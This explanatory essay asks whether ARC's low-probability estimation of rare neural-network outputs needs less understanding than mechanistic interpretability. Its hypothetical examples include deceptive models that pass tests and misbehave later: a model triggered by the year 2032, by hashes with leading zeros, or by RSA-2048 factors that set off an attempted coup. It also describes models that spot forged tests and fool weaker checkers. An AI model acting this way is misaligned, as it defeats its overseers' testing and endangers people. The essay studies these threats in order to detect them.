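# Does estimating a neural network's rare outputs require less understanding than mechanistic interpretability?

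## The problem of rare outputs and two ways to study a network

Low-probability estimation is the task of estimating how often a model's output has some property, over a given distribution of inputs, when the property is too rare to measure by running the model and counting. The models are neural networks, programs that learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. The property is usually something bad. For example, a network that writes code might sabotage its user once in ten billion requests. Its developers would want to know that before release, but they would be unlikely to see a single case in any practical test.

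Mechanistic interpretability is a larger and better-known field than low-probability estimation. Its researchers explain a network's behaviour by its internal parts, usually in terms a person can follow. Some researchers in low-probability estimation also want to derive their answers from the network's internals, but an algorithm would use the explanation and no person would need to read it. It is not obvious that this requires less understanding.

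### The quantity to estimate

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, build the problem from a model M, which turns an input into an output, a probability distribution D over inputs, and a formal yes-or-no test C, which returns 1 if an output has the property and 0 if it does not. They want to estimate

Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], for x drawn from D,

with far less computation than it would take to watch the event happen. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) takes over the same set-up. In experiments the property can be quite harmless, for instance that the model's top choice for the next word is "tree".

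A less harmless example motivates the work. It comes from *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024), by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that works on the theory of AI alignment. Wu and Hilton did their experiments there. In ARC's example, M is a powerful engineering assistant, x is a project description, and M(x) is the action the assistant suggests. C is a catastrophe detector, a program that labels each suggestion as catastrophic or not. ARC uses "catastrophic" only for things that must never happen, such as the destruction of all life on Earth, and does not count a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian.

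Nobody knows how to build C. ARC acknowledges this and assumes in its research that such a detector exists. C would need a reasonable chance of catching every real catastrophe, while still allowing for a useful model that almost never triggers it. ARC's default plan is to have a weaker, trusted AI system check the stronger one's suggestions. The checker would have more time to think, could question the stronger system, and would flag anything it couldn't understand. A capable enough M could still deceive it. The checker might also raise false alarms more often than a deceptive model makes mistakes, which would make the real mistakes hard to pick out. In 2024, ARC thought it was more likely to fail at estimation than at specifying a suitable definition of catastrophe, so it focused on estimation. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), which gives its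 author's personal views, calls the question of what to align a model to the most neglected part of the agenda. Until someone answers it, Pr[C(M(x)) = 1] is just the probability that a detector fires, which may differ from the probability of a catastrophe.

The probability also depends on the input distribution D. Inputs that are extremely rare under one distribution can be common under another, and Wu and Hilton give this as the main reason to care about tiny probabilities. Users who write "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, in effect shift the distribution on purpose. A good estimate for the wrong D can therefore mislead. ARC gives the example of a model that predicts it will see one particular input after release and would act on it, but its testers don't know the input exists and have chosen a D that assigns it zero probability.

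### What counting can show

The obvious method is to draw N random inputs from D, run the model on each, and report the fraction for which C returns 1. If the true probability is p, the chance that C doesn't return 1 for any of the N inputs is (1 − p)^N, which is close to e^(−Np) when p is small.

*Low probability estimation*, a talk by Hilton (2025), uses a budget of a billion runs for illustration. With that budget, an event with probability 10^-10 never appears in about 90% of tests, and an event with probability 10^-20 appears in only about one test in a hundred billion. The tester will most likely record zero for either event, even though the first is ten billion times likelier than the second. This is why Wu and Hilton call the sample mean uninformative for probabilities well below 1/N, where N is the number of runs.

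With no hits in N runs, the usual 95% upper confidence bound on p is about 3/N. A billion runs without a hit therefore bound p at about three in a billion, so a model that handles a billion requests a day from the same distribution could still average three catastrophes a day. Estimating p takes more runs than bounding it. The relative error of the sample mean is roughly 1/√(Np), so estimating p to within 10% takes about 100/p runs, or a trillion when p is 10^-10.

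Wu and Hilton reproduce this difficulty in experiments small enough that they can check the answers. They allow each method 2^16 (65,536) runs of the model and ask about events with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5. With that many runs, plain sampling misses a 10^-5 event about half the time and would find a 10^-9 event in only about one test in 15,000.

Developers employ "red teams" to search for bad inputs deliberately. The standard remedy, adversarial training, is to find inputs that make the model misbehave and train on them until it stops. If the red team finds nothing, there may be no bad inputs, or the search may have been too weak. Hilton describes a model that infers the current date from the documents it reads and behaves as its developers intend until it concludes that the year is 2032. To catch it, a tester has to forge documents that convince the model that it is 2032, and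 a capable model will detect inconsistencies in the forgeries.

Cryptography gives a cleaner example. A hash function scrambles its input into a string of bits that is easy to compute but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse. Suppose a network misbehaves only on inputs whose hash begins with a hundred zeros. A red team would have almost no chance of finding such an input. But someone who had found that condition inside the network could estimate its probability as 2^-100, or about 10^-30, by assuming that the hash behaves like a random one. In this case, estimating how common the examples are is far easier than finding one.

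Low-probability estimation exploits that gap. A tester who cannot forge a convincing newspaper from 2032 can fill in unknown details at random, such as the president's name, so that the resulting distribution includes a version that would fool the model. Hilton hopes an estimator could detect the danger without anyone producing that version. A red team's routine also counts as a distribution in this sense, and ARC proposes estimating how likely the routine was to succeed, whether or not it did. There are more sophisticated sampling methods, chiefly importance sampling, which draws from an altered distribution and corrects for the change, but they still depend on reaching some bad inputs.

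### What interpretability researchers look for

A neural network's weights are the numbers on its internal connections, and a large model has billions of them. Training adjusts the weights, which then stay fixed. Activations are the numbers the network computes, layer by layer, to turn an input into an output, and they change with every input.

Individual neurons, the units that carry activations, are hard to interpret because most of them respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, patterns of activation that often match something a person can name, such as a word, a sentiment or a place. A common tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few features from a very long list of candidates. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs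 a Logic of Inference* that different decompositions can fit the same activity, so the features researchers find depend partly on how they look for them.

A circuit is a set of parts that together carry out a computation. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced one in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They asked the model to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer, Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, the model answered Sacramento.

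OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes a smaller, simpler example. The company's researchers trained models on Python code while forcing almost all the weights to zero, so that each neuron had few connections. One of these models had to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit for this uses two neurons and a single attention operation, which copies the type of the opening mark. The circuit can do the task without the rest of the model, but deleting the circuit's few connections makes the model fail.

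Mechanistic interpretability researchers differ on how much of a network they want to explain. OpenAI describes the goal as to "completely reverse engineer" a model's computations, and the essay *An ambitious vision for interpretability* defends this goal of full understanding. Hu and colleagues define the field more modestly, as techniques for "succinctly explaining" behaviour by internal representations and computations. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned away from ambitious reverse engineering towards whatever helps with concrete safety problems. The meaning of "less understanding than mechanistic interpretability" therefore depends on whether the comparison is with the ambitious programme or with what most researchers in the field achieve in practice.

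### Deducing a number from structure

To turn partial knowledge of how a network is built into a probability, a researcher needs a rule for handling what they don't know. ARC starts with the presumption of independence, which treats quantities as unrelated unless there is a known reason for a relation.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a simple example in which inspecting C shows that it returns 1 only when the output meets three separate conditions. The conditions also appear to be independent, given the structure of M and D, and each holds one time in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10^-6 × 10^-6 × 10^-6 = 10^-18. Sampling would need about 10^18 runs to observe one catastrophe, while measuring the conditions separately takes about a million runs each, or 3 million in all.

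The 3 million is a rough figure. A million runs produce a one-in-a-million event once on average, but about 37% of the time they don't produce it at all. Estimating each of the three numbers to within 10% would take roughly 300 million runs, which is still far fewer than 10^18.

The estimate depends almost entirely on the assumption that the conditions are independent. If one knows only that each condition has a probability of 10^-6, the probability of all three together could be anywhere from zero, if two of them exclude each other, to 10^-6, if they always occur together. Wrongly assuming independence could therefore make the estimate too low by a factor of a trillion. Checking that the quantities are uncorrelated is not enough. If a number is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, it has zero correlation with its square, even though it completely determines the square. *Estimating Rare Events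 in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* identifies this as a source of bias in one existing method, which splits activations into uncorrelated parts and then treats the parts as independent.

ARC does not think the presumption is always right. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that an estimate built on such assumptions "could have terrible performance". ARC claims that when the presumption fails, it fails for a reason, and that someone who finds the reason can use it to correct the estimate.

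ARC calls estimates of this kind mechanistic. It has no formal definition of the word, but roughly it means deducing a number from a network's structure instead of inferring it from cases. *Competing with sampling* illustrates the difference with a network that takes strings of n bits. A crude look at the network's structure suggests that its average output is 0, but a researcher runs it on a hundred inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling therefore gives an average of 1. A mechanistic estimate has to be 100/2^n, which is about one in ten million for 30-bit strings. It counts the hundred ones and leaves every other input at 0, because nobody has given a structural reason to expect more ones.

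If the network does return 1 everywhere, the estimate is badly wrong, and ARC accepts that. It thinks there would then be a short explanation of why the output is always 1, and the estimator may return 1 only after someone supplies that explanation. This rule matters because a model that behaves well on every tested input may do so because it has detected a test. An estimator that assumes unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour would miss any bad behaviour outside the tests.

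By this standard, the example with the three conditions is a hybrid, because the multiplication relies on structure but each one-in-a-million figure comes from counting. A strictly mechanistic estimate would have to deduce those figures too. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) uses chess to illustrate how demanding this is. If mechanistic estimates can always keep up with sampling, as ARC conjectures in its matching sampling principle, then one could predict how often one chess-playing network beats another by reasoning about the rules and the strengths and weaknesses of each side's strategies, without having the networks play.

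### Less legible, or less complete?

An estimator of this kind needs an explanation of the network. An explanation is legible if a person can follow it, and complete if it covers every learned mechanism that affects the quantity being estimated. These properties are unrelated, so an explanation can lack one and still have the other.

The Dallas circuit is legible but far from complete. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and stress that even their successes capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Their diagrams include "error nodes" for the part of the computation that the features don't capture. The quotation-mark circuit is also legible and, for its one small task, about as complete as circuits get, though OpenAI notes that large parts of the same models remain uninterpreted.

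ARC wants roughly the reverse of the Dallas circuit. Its explanation would be an object in some formal language, possibly as large as the network and just as unreadable, which an algorithm would take as input to return a probability. Hilton concedes that "explanation" may be a poor word for something no human needs to understand. According to *Competing with sampling*, other interpretability research aims at a "partial, human understanding" of networks, whereas ARC wants a "full, algorithmic understanding". ARC openly gives up legibility but does not say it is giving up completeness, and the word "full" suggests that it wants a more complete understanding than most other interpretability researchers do.

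The parts an explanation leaves out can matter a great deal for rare events. Suppose the detector with three conditions also fires by a fourth route that nobody noticed, one time in a trillion. The three-condition account is as readable as before and still describes the network's typical behaviour almost exactly, but its estimate of 10^-18 is now a million times too low, because nearly all of the probability lies in the route it left out. The usual tools are prone to this kind of gap. A sparse autoencoder learns its features from sampled activations, and ARC warns that if catastrophic inputs are rare, the sample will probably contain none, so the autoencoder may never learn the features that matter most for the estimate.

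In *Returning to ARC* (2026), ARC's executive director distinguishes the Center's work from most interpretability research. The director makes an exception for ambitious interpretability, at least when researchers want explanations strong enough to train a model against, and describes that programme in a footnote as "quite similar to ARC's agenda".

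## The case that estimation needs less, because no human has to read the explanation

Even if the two programmes are similar, ARC's doesn't need an explanation that is small or that a person can understand, which interpretability researchers often want. Paul Christiano, now ARC's executive director, argued in ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* (2022) that finding such an explanation was probably "a significantly higher bar" than finding any explanation at all.

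Mechanistic interpretability researchers describe their field partly in terms of human understanding. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, start from the view that networks contain implicit explanations that people can extract and understand. ARC expects large networks to contain structures too complex for people to understand. Matolcsi (2025), in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, adds a practical reason not to require human understanding. ARC wants a method that keeps working as models grow, so the method can't depend on people understanding everything in them. Matolcsi left ARC because he doubted the agenda would work, but he does not dispute this part of it.

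Christiano's own example shows that the two programmes would still have much in common. A model predicts that a smiling face will appear on a camera, either because a person will be standing there or because someone will tamper with the camera so that it shows a picture. A useful explanation has to distinguish these cases. If a single neuron represented the model's prediction that a person is present, finding that neuron would be the hard part for both an interpretability researcher and ARC. Real representations are messier, but Christiano thought the same would hold for a direction in the activations or some complicated function of them.

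He therefore concluded that ARC's plan needs interpretability to make progress and leaves some of its core problems unsolved. He also allowed that ARC's goal could be the more ambitious one, because an explanation that seems intuitively right might not count as a valid formal argument. Removing the human reader makes the task easier only if the formal standard is no harder to meet than the reader's.

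### Turning explanation into a search

The main attraction of a formal standard for explanations is that a computer can apply it. If we can define an explanation precisely and write a program that checks candidates, a computer can search for a good one. Gradient descent, which trains networks by adjusting their weights step by step to reduce an error score, could then be used to find explanations too.

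Christiano first considered the simplest reason to expect that finding an explanation is feasible. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters. If some behaviour of GPT-3 had an explanation no larger than that, a blind search for the explanation would take no longer than a blind search for the model. For a search that improves the model in small steps, the argument requires that each small change to the model need only a small change to the explanation.

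Christiano then gave a counterexample to the premise. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules, which take perhaps 200 bits to write down. A regularity in the grid's behaviour might depend on one particular pattern of 250 cells, so its explanation can be larger than the rules. But such a pattern matters only if it often arises by chance. Gliders, which are small shapes that travel across the grid, do arise this way, and someone who searches random grids with as much computation as the simulation uses should find them too. On this basis, Christiano conjectured that finding an explanation takes no more computation than finding and running the model. His evidence was that the conjecture looked plausible and that ARC had found no clear counterexample.

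*Competing with sampling* gives a more exact version, called "train and explain". For every training algorithm, there should be an explaining algorithm that takes at most a constant multiple of the training time. It would receive the same random seed, follow the training run, and build its explanation as structure forms in the network. If explaining cost as much as training, a model would cost developers twice as much, which ARC considers a small price for avoiding catastrophe.

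Nobody has shown that such an algorithm exists for realistic networks. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano gives "less than 50-50" odds that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it. He still thinks a well-posed search problem is progress, because much of the difficulty in alignment has been defining the goal.

### How accurate the estimate has to be

A second argument is that the estimate doesn't have to be very accurate. ARC wants to detect a deceptive model, one that behaves well during training so that it can do harm later. Catastrophic actions are complicated, so a benign model is very unlikely to take one by accident. A deceptive model sometimes chooses them, and even one that is very good at recognising tests will occasionally mistake a test for a real situation. Its rate of catastrophe should therefore be far higher than a benign model's, even if both rates are tiny.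 To tell the two apart, an estimator only has to detect that the model would deliberately cause a catastrophe in some circumstances.

As an example of the kind of structure it would look for, ARC describes a detector that represents each action as a point in an abstract space and fires only if the point lies too far out in 20 particular directions at once. If the model has a feature that pushes its actions out in each direction, and each feature is active one time in a hundred, the presumption of independence gives a probability of (1/100)^20, or 10^-40, that all 20 are active at once. If all 20 figures were too low by a factor of two, the product would be too low by a factor of 2^20, about a million, and the corrected estimate would be 10^-34. If a deceptive model slipped up once in a trillion tests, that rate would still be far above the estimate.

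Hilton describes a smaller case in which a model checks three details of a document, including the president's name, before it misbehaves. The algorithm identifies three neurons and determines from the model's internals that the model will misbehave if all three fire together. It doesn't need an input that makes them fire, and nobody has to know which neuron checks the name.

This tolerance has limits, because an estimator that gets the individual probabilities somewhat wrong still has to find the important dependencies. If the 20 features always fired together, for example, the true probability would be one in a hundred. There is also less room for error if a deceptive model waits for an extremely rare signal, such as the hash with a hundred leading zeros, since its probability of misbehaving could then be smaller than the error in the estimate for a benign model. An ARC researcher who replied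 to Matolcsi listed small estimates getting "lost in the noise" among the objections that seemed most serious.

In 2024, ARC also thought it would probably be too hard to find good explanations for every aspect of a model's behaviour, so it proposed to concentrate on behaviour that could lead to catastrophe. This was the strongest version of the claim that estimation needs less understanding, because the explanation would be less complete as well as less legible. Christiano withdrew it in a 2026 reply to Matolcsi, where he wrote that ARC now aims to explain everything in a purely computational system.

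### Passing a distribution through the layers

Layer-by-layer activation modelling is the simplest method that shows how an estimate can come from a network's internals without anyone interpreting them. ARC first joins the model M and the detector C into one large network whose output is 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. If x₀ is the input and fᵢ is the calculation that layer i performs, then each layer's activations follow from the previous layer's:

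xᵢ₊₁ = fᵢ(xᵢ).

If the input is random, so are the activations at every layer. Their exact distribution quickly becomes too complicated to write down, so the method replaces it with a simpler one at each layer. It starts with the input distribution, approximates the distribution of the first layer's activations, uses that to approximate the second layer's, and continues to the last layer. The estimate is the probability that the final distribution assigns to the output 1.

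If the starting distribution were a finite list of inputs, the calculation would be exact, but it would amount to ordinary testing and would reveal a catastrophe only if the list already contained an input that causes one. ARC's first real proposal uses Gaussian distributions, the many-variable version of the bell curve. A Gaussian is fully described by the mean of each activation and the covariance of each pair, which measures how far the two vary together. After each layer, the method picks the Gaussian with the same means and covariances as the layer's output. This choice minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one distribution approximates another.

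We can illustrate the procedure with a toy network that takes 100 independent inputs, each drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The first layer replaces every negative number with zero, a common operation called a ReLU. The second layer adds up the results, and the detector fires if the total exceeds 75.

- After the first layer, each number has a mean of about 0.399 and a variance of about 0.341.
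- After the second, the total has a mean of 39.9 and a variance of 34.1, so its standard deviation is about 5.84.
- The threshold of 75 is 6.0 standard deviations above the mean, and a bell curve puts about 9 × 10^-10 of its probability beyond that point.

The calculation never runs the network on an input, and it would be the same whatever the 100 numbers represented. It underestimates the true probability, about 5 × 10^-8, by a factor of more than 50, because numbers that can't fall below zero have a longer upper tail than the bell curve. That error would matter for measuring the failure rate, but not for distinguishing this network from one that fails with probability 10^-40. Random sampling would need about 20 million runs to see the event once on average.

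ARC proposes using such estimates in training. A red team would choose the means and covariances of the input distribution to make the estimated probability of catastrophe as high as possible, and the developers would then train the model to lower that estimate. The red team would never have to produce an input that causes a catastrophe.

A second version of the method describes a layer's activations as a sum of features, much as a sparse autoencoder does, instead of as a single Gaussian. Each feature has its own independent random strength. ARC bounds the approximation error mathematically over a distribution that includes catastrophic inputs, rather than relying on sampled activations. In principle, even an event that no sample would contain can therefore affect which features the method learns.

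In practice the effect may be too small, because the error is an average and a rare event adds very little to it. ARC's example is a feature for "lethality", which could be very informative about catastrophes but almost useless for describing normal behaviour, so the method might well leave it out. ARC called finding a better error measure a major open question. It also regards the layer-by-layer framework as fundamentally flawed, partly because each layer's summary loses information about how earlier layers computed their results.

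### Counting solutions without finding any

Logical formulas are an example where the presumption of independence works well and one can see exactly why. Each variable in a formula is either true or false. A clause joins three variables with "or", and any of them may have a "not" in front. A formula joins many clauses with "and", so an assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies the formula only if it satisfies every clause. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether any assignment satisfies the formula, and #3-SAT is the problem of counting how many do. Counting them amounts to finding the probability that a random assignment satisfies the formula.

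A clause with three variables is false for only one of their eight possible settings, so a random assignment satisfies it with probability 7/8. If we treat the clauses as independent, a random assignment satisfies a formula with C clauses with probability (7/8)^C. In a small example from ARC with three clauses and five variables, this gives an estimate of about 21.4 satisfying assignments out of 32, compared with the actual count of 20.

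For 80 random clauses over 20 variables, the estimate is (7/8)^80, or about 2.3 × 10^-5. About 24 of the roughly one million (2^20) assignments should therefore satisfy the formula, and random guessing would take about 44,000 tries on average to find one. For 800 clauses over 200 variables, the estimate is about 4 × 10^-47, which is far too small to check by guessing but no harder to calculate.

This estimate is right on average over random formulas. If the clauses are drawn at random, with a coin flip deciding each "not", any fixed assignment satisfies each new clause with probability 7/8, whatever the earlier clauses were. It therefore satisfies all 80 with probability (7/8)^80. The independence comes from how the formulas are drawn. Since the same probability applies to each of the 2^20 (about a million) assignments, the average number of solutions over all such formulas is exactly 2^20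 × (7/8)^80, or about 24. The number still varies a lot between formulas, with a standard deviation of about 38, which is larger than the average.

The estimate can go badly wrong if a formula has a pattern. If none of the 80 clauses contains a "not", assignments with many true variables satisfy nearly all of them, and the expected number of solutions is about 31,000 instead of 24. ARC corrects for this by working out the probability separately for each possible number of true variables and averaging the results. A single variable can also skew the estimate. If it appears in 20 of the clauses, never with a "not", setting it to true satisfies all 20, and the expected count in an otherwise random formula rises to about 174. ARC uses linear regression to combine such corrections for all the variables. Each correction requires someone to point out the pattern, but not to solve the formula.

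### The hardness objection

There is reason to doubt that this can work for every network. Accurately estimating how often an arbitrary efficient program returns 1 is at least NP-hard, so a fast method would also solve a huge class of problems, including 3-SAT, that most computer scientists believe have no fast solution. They also believe that #3-SAT is hard even to approximate in the worst case. A network could contain a 3-SAT formula and misbehave whenever its input satisfies the formula, so an estimator that was always accurate would have to solve #3-SAT.

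Work outside AI supports both the objection and the exception for random formulas. *Fast Almost-Uniform Sampling of Random k-SAT Solutions* (2026) concerns formulas with k variables in each clause. In general, even approximately counting the solutions of such formulas becomes hard once a variable appears in about 2^(k/2) clauses, under the usual assumptions of complexity theory. Algorithms for random formulas can get past this limit by relying on the formulas' randomness.

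ARC accepts that accurate estimates are probably infeasible in general, but argues that what counts as a good enough estimate depends on where the formula came from. If the formula inside the network is random, (7/8)^C is a reasonable estimate even when nobody can tell whether a solution exists. That estimate may be far too low if training selected the formula.

Suppose a training process picks an assignment in advance and keeps only clauses that this assignment satisfies, until it has 200 clauses over 20 variables. The independence rule gives (7/8)^200, or about 2.5 × 10^-12. But at least one of the 2^20 assignments satisfies every clause, so the true probability is at least 9.5 × 10^-7, almost 400,000 times higher. Anyone who watched the process choose its clauses would know this immediately, while someone who saw only the finished formula might have to solve it first.

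ARC's hope depends on that difference. Training had the information needed to make the selection, which proves that a process that uses no more compute than training can have it. An estimator could first treat the network as random, then revise its estimate as training proceeds until the estimate reflects all the information that went into the network. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives a cryptographic reason for watching training instead of studying the finished weights. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn anything from its code beyond what it does. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, analysing them after training would be hopeless.

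The estimator would receive the information as advice, a description of the network's structure found by a machine. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* suggests that the advice could describe a new, more structured distribution of weights, from which the trained network looks like a random draw. That would turn the hard case of a selected formula back into the easy case of a random one. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* considers AlphaZero, a network that learned board games without any training data. The rules, the learning algorithm and a random seed determine the network completely and fit in a short program, but running that program means repeating the training. The advice might therefore be a series of programs, each longer than the last and faster to run.

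ARC has gone beyond the simple average for random formulas. Its *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* reports methods for random #3-SAT that roughly match or outperform sampling. These methods take no advice, since a random formula has no hidden structure to point out. Trained networks do have hidden structure, and under the reply to the hardness objection, an estimator for them may need everything that training used, even though no human has to read its explanation. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem in which an estimator has to find and use structure.

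## The case that a good estimate needs the whole network explained

The argument that estimating rare outputs requires a complete explanation of the network rests on two premises. Any mechanism in the network can produce a rare event, and missing one mechanism can throw off the estimate of a tiny probability by orders of magnitude. If both are true, an estimator can't safely leave out any mechanism. Low-probability estimation would then require as much understanding as the most ambitious kind of interpretability, except that the explanation wouldn't have to be readable by humans.

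### What one omission does to a small probability

The premise about orders of magnitude follows mostly from arithmetic. In the detector example, the estimate was too low because it missed a fourth route to an alarm. An explanation can also list every part of a network and still miss a relation between two of them. *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a circuit with three input bits that are each 1 half the time. One gate outputs 1 if the first and second bits are both 1, another outputs 1 if the second and third bits are both 1, and the circuit outputs 1 if both gates do. Each gate outputs 1 a quarter of the time, so multiplying under the presumption of independence gives 1/16. The true probability is 1/8, because only three bits have to be 1 and the multiplication counted the second bit twice.

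A factor of two would hardly matter, but the error grows with the number of gates. If 20 gates share one bit, multiplying their probabilities gives 4^-20, or about 9 × 10^-13. The true probability is 2^-21, or about 5 × 10^-7. Overlooking the shared bit makes the estimate too low by a factor of more than 500,000.

Matolcsi uses a thought experiment to support the premise that any mechanism might be involved. He asks how likely ChatGPT is, when given ten words picked at random from an English dictionary, to write at least a hundred words and end with "I want to kill you". The text could turn into a story with that ending in a great many unlikely ways, and he doesn't see how anyone could estimate their total probability. If ChatGPT can also search the web while it writes, the probability depends on what it finds.

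The premise is more convincing for a phrase than for a catastrophe. A model can produce five words by accident, but ARC expects that it would almost never take a complicated catastrophic action that way. The remaining catastrophes are deliberate, and estimating their probability may still require explaining more than the mechanism that makes the decision. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, deceptive alignment, like all cognition, "lives in how the components interact", so finding each neuron harmless when examined separately would be very little evidence that the network is safe.

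### Two layers that compute the same thing

In an example from ARC, layer-by-layer estimation fails on a network with only two layers. Let h be a complicated function that returns 1 for half of all inputs and 0 for the rest, in a pattern that looks random. The first layer takes an input x and passes on the pair (x, h(x)). The second layer receives this pair as (x, y), computes h(x) again, and outputs 1 if the result equals y. Since y is h(x), the network always outputs 1.

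A layer-by-layer estimator has to summarise the first layer's output before moving to the second. The function h is too complicated for the summary to capture how y depends on x, so the summary contains only the distribution of x and the fact that y is 1 half the time. The estimator then treats h(x) and y as independent coin flips, which match half the time, so its estimate is 0.5.

The error can be much larger. Suppose the network computes 40 such bits, recomputes them, and outputs 1 only if all 40 match. The network always outputs 1, but the same method estimates the probability of that output as 2^-40, about one in a trillion.

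According to ARC, the method goes wrong because it approximates at every layer and assumes that the errors are unrelated, while layers that process information in similar ways produce related errors. The remedy is to notice that both layers do the same calculation and to treat h(x) as one coin flip. The two copies then agree whichever way it lands, so the estimate is 1. This doesn't require anyone to understand h. The estimator has to account for the same h appearing twice, but it can still treat the inside of h as random. So the example supports the demand for completeness about the relations between parts, but it also shows that some of the detail can stay unexplained.

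ARC concluded that an estimator has to model the activations of all layers together, which creates a dilemma. One option is to allow only combinations of activations that some real input would produce. The estimate is then the exact frequency of catastrophe over some set of real inputs, which rules out some reasonable estimates. ARC's example is a function drawn at random from a collection in which half the functions always return 0 and the other half return 1 on a single input out of N. If nobody can feasibly tell the two kinds apart, a reasonable estimate of how often the function returns 1 is 1/(2N), the average of 0 and 1/N. An estimator restricted to real inputs can't give that answer. It would generally have to return 0, because it can return more than 0 only if the special input exists and is in its set.

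The other option is to allow impossible combinations of activations. But a network might check its activations for consistency, and the estimator would then wrongly predict that the checks sometimes fail. ARC tentatively suggests tracking only summary properties, such as means and covariances. These would be allowed to contradict one another as long as nobody knows of a specific contradiction.

### When the error is larger than the answer

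Even an estimator that has found every mechanism still has to approximate, and the accumulated error may be far larger than the probability it estimates. Hilton counted this "noise" objection among the most serious.

An estimator that always returns 0 can meet ARC's own accuracy target if the event is rare enough. Under the matching sampling principle, a mechanistic estimate may have an average squared error of at most V/N, where V is the variance of the output and N is the number of random samples that the same amount of computation allows. For a yes-or-no event with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p), so the typical error may be as large as about √(p/N). If N is a billion and p is 10^-12, that is about 3 × 10^-11, or some thirty times the probability itself. An estimate of 0 is off by only 10^-12, so it meets the target. The same is true whenever p is below about 1/N, which is the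 range where low-probability estimation is supposed to help.

An estimator that only matches sampling is therefore no use for rare events. *Competing with sampling* predicts that an estimator that matches sampling on every network will do much better on highly structured networks, such as trained ones. There is some evidence that approximation error need not swamp a small probability. ARC's researchers found in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* that their method's advantage over sampling grew as the true probability fell. But their networks had random weights, so they contained no learned mechanisms that the method could have missed.

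Matolcsi describes a case, originally from Christiano, in which even a perfect estimate would be too small to be useful. An AI behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge. It can check the factors by multiplying them, and if they are right, it attempts a coup. Any distribution of inputs that testers write down beforehand will give the correct factors an astronomically low probability, so training the model to lower its estimated risk would have almost no effect on this plan. Matolcsi knew of no proposed solution.

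Hilton later suggested that testers could define a distribution without being able to produce examples from it, such as "inputs whose hash begins with a long string of zeros". For RSA-2048, they could ask about inputs that contain the correct factors, whatever those are. The probability of a coup would then be close to 1, and noise would no longer matter. But a person or search process would first have to find that distribution. The best clue would be a mechanism inside the network that multiplies two numbers and compares the product with RSA-2048, and an incomplete explanation might leave that mechanism out.

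### Following only the paths that lead to an alarm

Much of a large model presumably has nothing to do with catastrophes. An estimator could probably ignore any mechanisms for conjugating French verbs, for example, without becoming less accurate. On this view, only the mechanisms that can trigger the catastrophe detector need to be explained, so the explanation can be much smaller than the network. ARC once hoped to use this by connecting the model to the detector and working backwards from the detector's output. Matolcsi, who was at ARC at the time, reports that it had no actual plan for tracing that output back.

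The idea is sound if the aim is to find a danger. If an estimator correctly identifies one route to catastrophe with a probability of 10^-12, the total probability of catastrophe is at least 10^-12, whatever else the network contains. ARC's argument that a rough estimate is enough to expose a deceptive model relies on this.

Showing that a model is safe is harder, because the estimator has to establish that all the routes together have a low probability, so it must have examined or ruled out every one. ARC also needs to show safety, because it wants to train models until the estimated risk is acceptably small. If the estimator detects only nine routes out of ten, training could remove those nine and bring the estimate close to zero while the tenth remains. Matolcsi gives this as a reason the estimate would have to be very reliable before anyone trained against it.

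It is also hard to tell in advance which mechanisms are irrelevant. In Hilton's model that changes its behavior in the year 2032, the mechanism that recalls who is president would look harmless and usually be harmless, but it is part of the trigger. A deceptive model would likewise use general abilities such as planning and memory both for its ordinary work and for deciding when to stop behaving well.

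Interpretability researchers have a milder version of this problem, because their circuits may leave out something that matters. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) tests three published circuits. One identifies who receives something in a sentence about two people, another completes a range of years with a later year, and the third fills in the documentation of a Python function. The test replaces the activity outside each circuit with activity from other inputs and measures how far the output departs from the full model's. The paper examines the inputs with the largest discrepancies and argues that researchers should judge circuits by these worst cases as well as by their average performance.

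Only the worst cases matter for rare events. A circuit whose output differed from its model's on one input in ten thousand would look excellent by most standards, but that error rate is a million times larger than a probability of 10^-10.

So an estimator can skip a mechanism if it takes little computation to show that the mechanism can't affect the alarm. That may be possible for mechanisms that handle French verbs, but probably not for a capable model's general abilities, which are likely to be the hardest parts to explain.

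### Facts with no explanation inside the network

If an estimator has to explain nearly everything in a network, that goal needs to be coherent, and Matolcsi's biggest worry in his 2025 criticism was that it isn't. For example, the language model GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama". A full explanation would involve the 2008 election and the economic conditions behind it, none of which is in the network. An explanation based only on the network has to treat the pairing as a brute fact about the training data, which ARC calls an empirical regularity.

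If an explanation can include brute facts, someone has to decide which facts qualify. Tests can also show that a model behaves well whenever we ask it to. If an estimator accepted this regularity without explanation, a deceptive model could pass.

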